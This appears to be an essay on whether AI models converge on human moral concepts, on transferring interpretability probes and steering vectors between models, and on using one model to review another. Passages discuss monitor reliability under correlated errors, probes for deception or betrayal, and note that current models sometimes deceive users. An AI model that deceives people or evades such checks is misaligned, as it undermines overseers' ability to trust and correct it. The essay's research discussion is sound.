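Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs had very different ancestors but evolved similar bodies, because they all needed to swim fast and save energy. Squid are also aquatic predators, but they have no backbone and look nothing like sharks. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that learners likewise form similar concepts when they face similar data and pressures, and when few solutions would work. The similarity may disappear when any of these conditions changes. Convergence alone therefore doesn't show that a concept reflects the structure of the world, because it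 may result from what the learners have in common.

On this view, a very wide range of learners should converge on arithmetic, because every learner has limited memory and computing power, and knowing that 3 + 2 = 5 replaces separate facts about apples, sheep and coins. Even aliens should discover it. They should also have concepts like containers and tools if they live at a similar scale to ours, and concepts like money and promises if they study people. Most moral concepts presumably belong with money and promises.

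The hypothesis therefore makes different predictions for systems trained in different ways. Language models should have similar moral concepts, because they all learn from human text. AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, should have no concept of a broken promise. A language model trained for a long time with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks, falls in between. It starts with human moral concepts but may gradually alter them if other concepts earn more reward. Its arithmetic should change less, because most tasks penalise wrong sums.

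The essay's main evidence of fragility comes from image classifiers. They usually agree with people about what a photograph shows, but a change that people can barely see can make a classifier label an apple as a toaster. Fort and colleagues reduced this problem by making the classifier give consistent answers at several resolutions. Fooling the improved classifiers took changes that people could recognise, such as colouring an elephant green and adding spikes to make it a dinosaur. The network's human-like concept of an elephant therefore depended on its design as well as on the pictures.

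The same could happen to moral concepts when a system searches for the best possible act instead of judging ordinary ones. Suppose a model and a group of people score 1,000 acts for kindness. They agree exactly on 999 of them, with scores that range from −2.5 to 2.5 and have a standard deviation of 1. The model scores the remaining act at 3, and people score it at −3. The two sets of scores correlate at about 0.98, but a system that chooses the act the model scores highest will choose the one people consider cruellest. An average similarity score can't rule this out, so the hopeful argument depends on agreement about extreme and unfamiliar cases as well as common ones.

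Supporters of a natural concept of goodness also accept that training matters. In Vals and davidad's dialogue *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, davidad, who directs a safe AI research programme at the British agency ARIA, calls AlphaZero a compelling example of an amoral optimiser. He considers it crucial that today's models absorbed human literature before they began to pursue goals. But he expects such models to move closer to goodness as they improve themselves, provided they start near enough to it. The *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* instead implies that strong optimisation could pull them away from it.

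Comparing versions of one model saved at intervals during reinforcement learning would help test these predictions. Researchers would track how far moral and mathematical concepts move relative to neutral ones, and whether the moral concepts move towards or away from human judgments. Even a favourable result might not hold for later systems. In a discussion of davidad's views in *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform*, one commenter doubts that any evidence could show that current models' good behaviour will survive a new kind of training. Another compares optimism about this to evolution building a well-behaved hindbrain and considering the job done before the prefrontal cortex appeared.

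### Objections to the convergent account

Readers of *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* questioned whether it differs much from Wentworth's hypothesis. Wings evolved several times because the laws of aerodynamics allow few ways to fly, so convergence among animals is hard to separate from structure in the world. One commenter added that the pressures that matter, accurate prediction and efficient use of resources, apply to nearly all learners. The commenter thought the idea would lose its value if agreement required more shared conditions than these, and guessed that different kinds of agent wouldn't reliably agree on the concept of "good" as humans understand it.

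This objection works better for arithmetic than for morality. The two hypotheses make nearly the same prediction about a concept that almost every learner needs, but their predictions differ for concepts that are useful only in particular circumstances, as moral concepts may be. Another commenter argued that moral instincts are adaptations to life as social primates that cooperate with non-relatives, so intelligent insects living in colonies might not share our idea of "good". Someone replied that instincts are different from concepts. People are neither wholly selfish nor wholly altruistic, but they have concepts of both. An AI system could similarly represent human goodness without having human instincts.

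Researchers also disagree about whether the world determines which things belong together. Colours that are close together in their red, green and blue components may be far apart in hue, saturation and lightness. If no description is more correct than the others, two learners may group things alike only because they happen to describe them alike. A defender of natural abstractions replied that researchers can define concepts using information theory, which doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. Stretching the coordinates can change CKA and neighbour overlap, so these measures can't settle the dispute.

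One commenter proposed training one model on another's answers and checking whether the two generalise in the same way. For example, model A could classify 20 acts as permissible or not, model B could learn from those answers, and both could then judge ten new acts. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sets of ten answers, so a perfect match would be good evidence that the two models had drawn the same distinction, provided the answers weren't nearly all "permissible". Repeating the test with a mathematical distinction, such as prime versus composite, would show which kind of concept transfers more reliably between models.

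### Moving safety tools between models

A probe for deception or cruelty would be more useful if researchers could build it once and move it to each new model. Moving a probe requires the old and new models to arrange concepts similarly, and moving a steering vector also requires them to respond to those concepts similarly. Neither requires the models to give the same moral verdicts.

In the simplest case, described in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), independently trained copies of a transformer computed the same function, but their coordinates differed by a random rotation. Fitting that rotation on a single batch of activations was enough to move sparse-autoencoder features and steering vectors between them. *Features of SAEs are universal* therefore recommends rotating a steering vector before using it in another model. Without the rotation, the vector's cosine similarity with the intended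 direction would typically have a magnitude of only about 0.04 in a layer with 512 neurons. The models in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* were very small (the largest was Pythia-70m), so the results are weak evidence about commercial systems.

If value concepts converge this well across larger and more varied models, tools will take much less work to build. Fitting a rotation requires only text that both models can process, whereas a new probe requires labelled examples, and labelling moral examples is slow and contentious. If value concepts diverge, researchers will have to repeat that work for each model, and perhaps after each round of post-training. In either case, they should test every transferred tool. With 200 labelled examples, they could measure an accuracy of 90 per cent to within about four percentage points.

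If models converge, a tool moved from one to another would also carry over its flaws. Suppose a probe for cruelty misses 5 per cent of cruel passages, mostly those without physical violence. If researchers move it to a second model that represents cruelty identically, it will miss the same passages there. If two separately built probes each missed 5 per cent but their errors were unrelated, only 0.25 per cent of cruel passages would be missed by both. Building some tools from scratch may therefore be worthwhile even when transfer works.

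Usama and Chang expect interpretability findings about how models process a question to carry over between models, but not findings about how they reach an answer, because the models' similarity scores fell sharply between these stages. For values, this would mean that a probe that detects whether a passage describes a betrayal might transfer, but one that detects whether the model is about to betray someone might not. Usama and Chang also switched off individual attention heads in six models and retested each model on problems it had solved. Switching off the most influential head tested changed 63 per cent of the answers in one model but only 20 per cent in others. Researchers therefore can't assume that equivalent parts matter equally in different models, though this doesn't show that the models reason differently, because switching off a head disrupts a model in many ways.

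Trask is much more optimistic. He argues that if concepts are stable enough to transplant, researchers can probably isolate dangerous capabilities and build systems that are good at desirable tasks and bad at harmful ones. But a pharmacist and a poisoner use the same concept of a lethal dose, so finding a concept doesn't separate its good uses from its bad ones. He also expects AI progress to level off once models have learned every concept, which would remove the worst risks of self-improvement. But even if concepts are finite, models could keep getting better at using them, just as chess players kept improving for centuries after everyone knew how the six kinds of piece moved.

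Arithmetic is convenient for developing interpretability methods because every answer is easy to check. But if models agree more on mathematics than on values, a method that transfers perfectly between models on addition could still fail on honesty. Researchers therefore need to validate each method on the value concepts they plan to use it for.

### Using one model to check another

Developers can use one model to review another's work, and investigate where the two disagree. How well this works depends on how often the models make the same mistakes, and only indirectly on whether their representations are similar. The reviewer needs to share enough concepts with the first model to understand its work, but ideally it would make different mistakes.

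In this invented example, two models each get 10 per cent of a set of two-choice questions wrong. The table compares unrelated errors with errors that have a correlation of 0.6.

| | Unrelated errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the models disagree | 18% | 7.2% |
| First model's errors that disagreement exposes | 90% | 36% |
| Agreed answers that are wrong | 1.2% | 6.9% |

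A developer who counted only disagreements would think the correlated pair was better, but would find far fewer errors with it. Studies of correlated errors have found that models' mistakes do overlap in practice.

Similar representations don't make agreement more trustworthy. Usama and Chang warn that their evidence doesn't support an assumption sometimes made in safety arguments, that converging models are converging on the truth. Across all the subjects they tested, average CKA, a measure of how similar two models' representations are, was 0.897 on hard problems, which few models solved, and 0.830 on easy ones. For pairs of models, it was 0.959 when both were wrong and 0.897 when both were right. A separate test on four base models showed the same pattern, so instruction training probably didn't cause it.

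Usama and Chang suggest that models spread their attention more evenly over a hard problem, which makes their internal states less distinctive, but only correlations support this explanation. The high scores for untrained networks and the opposite result in mathematics are also reasons not to treat similarity as a sign of error. The warning is still sound, because two models can represent a problem alike and both get it wrong. When several models answer together, Usama and Chang recommend choosing models whose answers differ, rather than models with dissimilar representations. The same advice would make sense for choosing a reviewer.

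Moral disagreements are harder to interpret than disagreements about sums, which calculation can settle. If two models disagree about whether a doctor should break a patient's confidence, one may have left out a relevant fact, such as a threat to a third person, or they may give privacy different weight. Developers could have each model list the relevant facts before giving a verdict. Disagreement about the facts would point to an error, but if the models agreed on the facts and still reached different verdicts, a human would need to decide.

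### Whether models should agree on values

Thoughtful people disagree about euthanasia, and it isn't obvious that every AI system should give the same answer. Pluralists think there are several reasonable ways to weigh competing values, such as autonomy and the protection of life. They could see it as a loss if a few widely used models all gave the same verdict, because one way of weighing those values might crowd out the others.

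Even a pluralist has reasons to want models to agree on concepts. People can argue productively about how much liberty matters only if they mean roughly the same thing by "liberty", and a model can describe both sides of a dispute only if it represents both. Pluralism also doesn't justify every difference between models. If two models disagree about euthanasia because they started training from different random numbers, neither verdict represents a community or a considered moral view. Researchers could test for this by checking whether disagreements between models resemble disagreements between people.

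Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, ethics may resemble arithmetic, and capable minds should eventually agree on it. In a discussion with Vals, davidad says he expects independent minds to value compassion, non-coercion and the relief of suffering, but not necessarily to adopt "one human, one vote". He also thinks diversity is worth preserving and objects to maximising any single measure of how good the world is. A realist with these views can therefore want models to agree on basic principles and differ on much else.

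In davidad and Alfour's *Dialogue* (2026), davidad argues that leading language models grasped a natural abstraction of goodness between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Gabriel Alfour replies that neither people nor models have found one. He thinks that human moral judgment fails badly outside familiar situations, and that a real discovery would help settle questions about abortion, embryo selection and concentrated power. When davidad offers answers on abortion, based partly on whether a fetus could survive outside the womb, Alfour disputes that criterion. The exchange shows that the claimed discovery is far from producing agreement, though it doesn't refute moral realism, since people also disagree about questions that have correct answers.

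The evidence for davidad's claim is hard for others to check. He says that question-and-answer benchmarks don't capture this kind of goodness at all, and that people with more than 1,000 hours of experience with language models can judge a new model in about two hours. Alfour objects that models give contradictory moral answers depending on the prompt, and that the answers reflect the psychology of the person drawing them out. Experienced judges could address part of this objection by independently rating the same models without knowing which was which. If their ratings agreed and predicted how the models behaved in new situations, the claim would be much stronger. davidad accepts that current models sometimes deceive users and don't reliably embody goodness.

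Agreement with people may not be enough either. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad discuss the argument that natural selection shaped some human values in ways that undermine them. For example, a tendency to favour one's own group could have spread because it helped our ancestors survive, whether or not it was morally justified. Given humanity's moral record, Dale and Saad think that aligning AI with human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one. On this view, a model that disagrees with most people might be right, but it might also be badly wrong, and we couldn't tell which from the disagreement alone.

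How much agreement safety requires also depends on what people ask AI systems to do. A system that shaped the long-term future on its own would need almost exactly the right values. Carlsmith argues that developers should instead build systems that follow instructions and refuse opportunities to seize power, which leaves more room for error. An image classifier can be reliable enough without matching human judgment on every possible picture, and a system's motives might likewise be safe enough without being fully human. He still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on systems that have strange motives and are more intelligent than people, partly because the behaviour of such systems in new situations is harder to predict.

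Carlsmith's approach would require models to share people's understanding of a smaller set of concepts, such as permission, deception and being shut down. They could differ on euthanasia or modern architecture without much danger. But if Yudkowsky is right that corrigibility depends on the thinker as much as other human values do, this smaller set includes some of the concepts models are most likely to disagree about. Corrigibility vectors partially transferred between Llama and Qwen models, which is mildly encouraging, but those tests used questions with two prepared answers and models far weaker than the systems that worry Yudkowsky.
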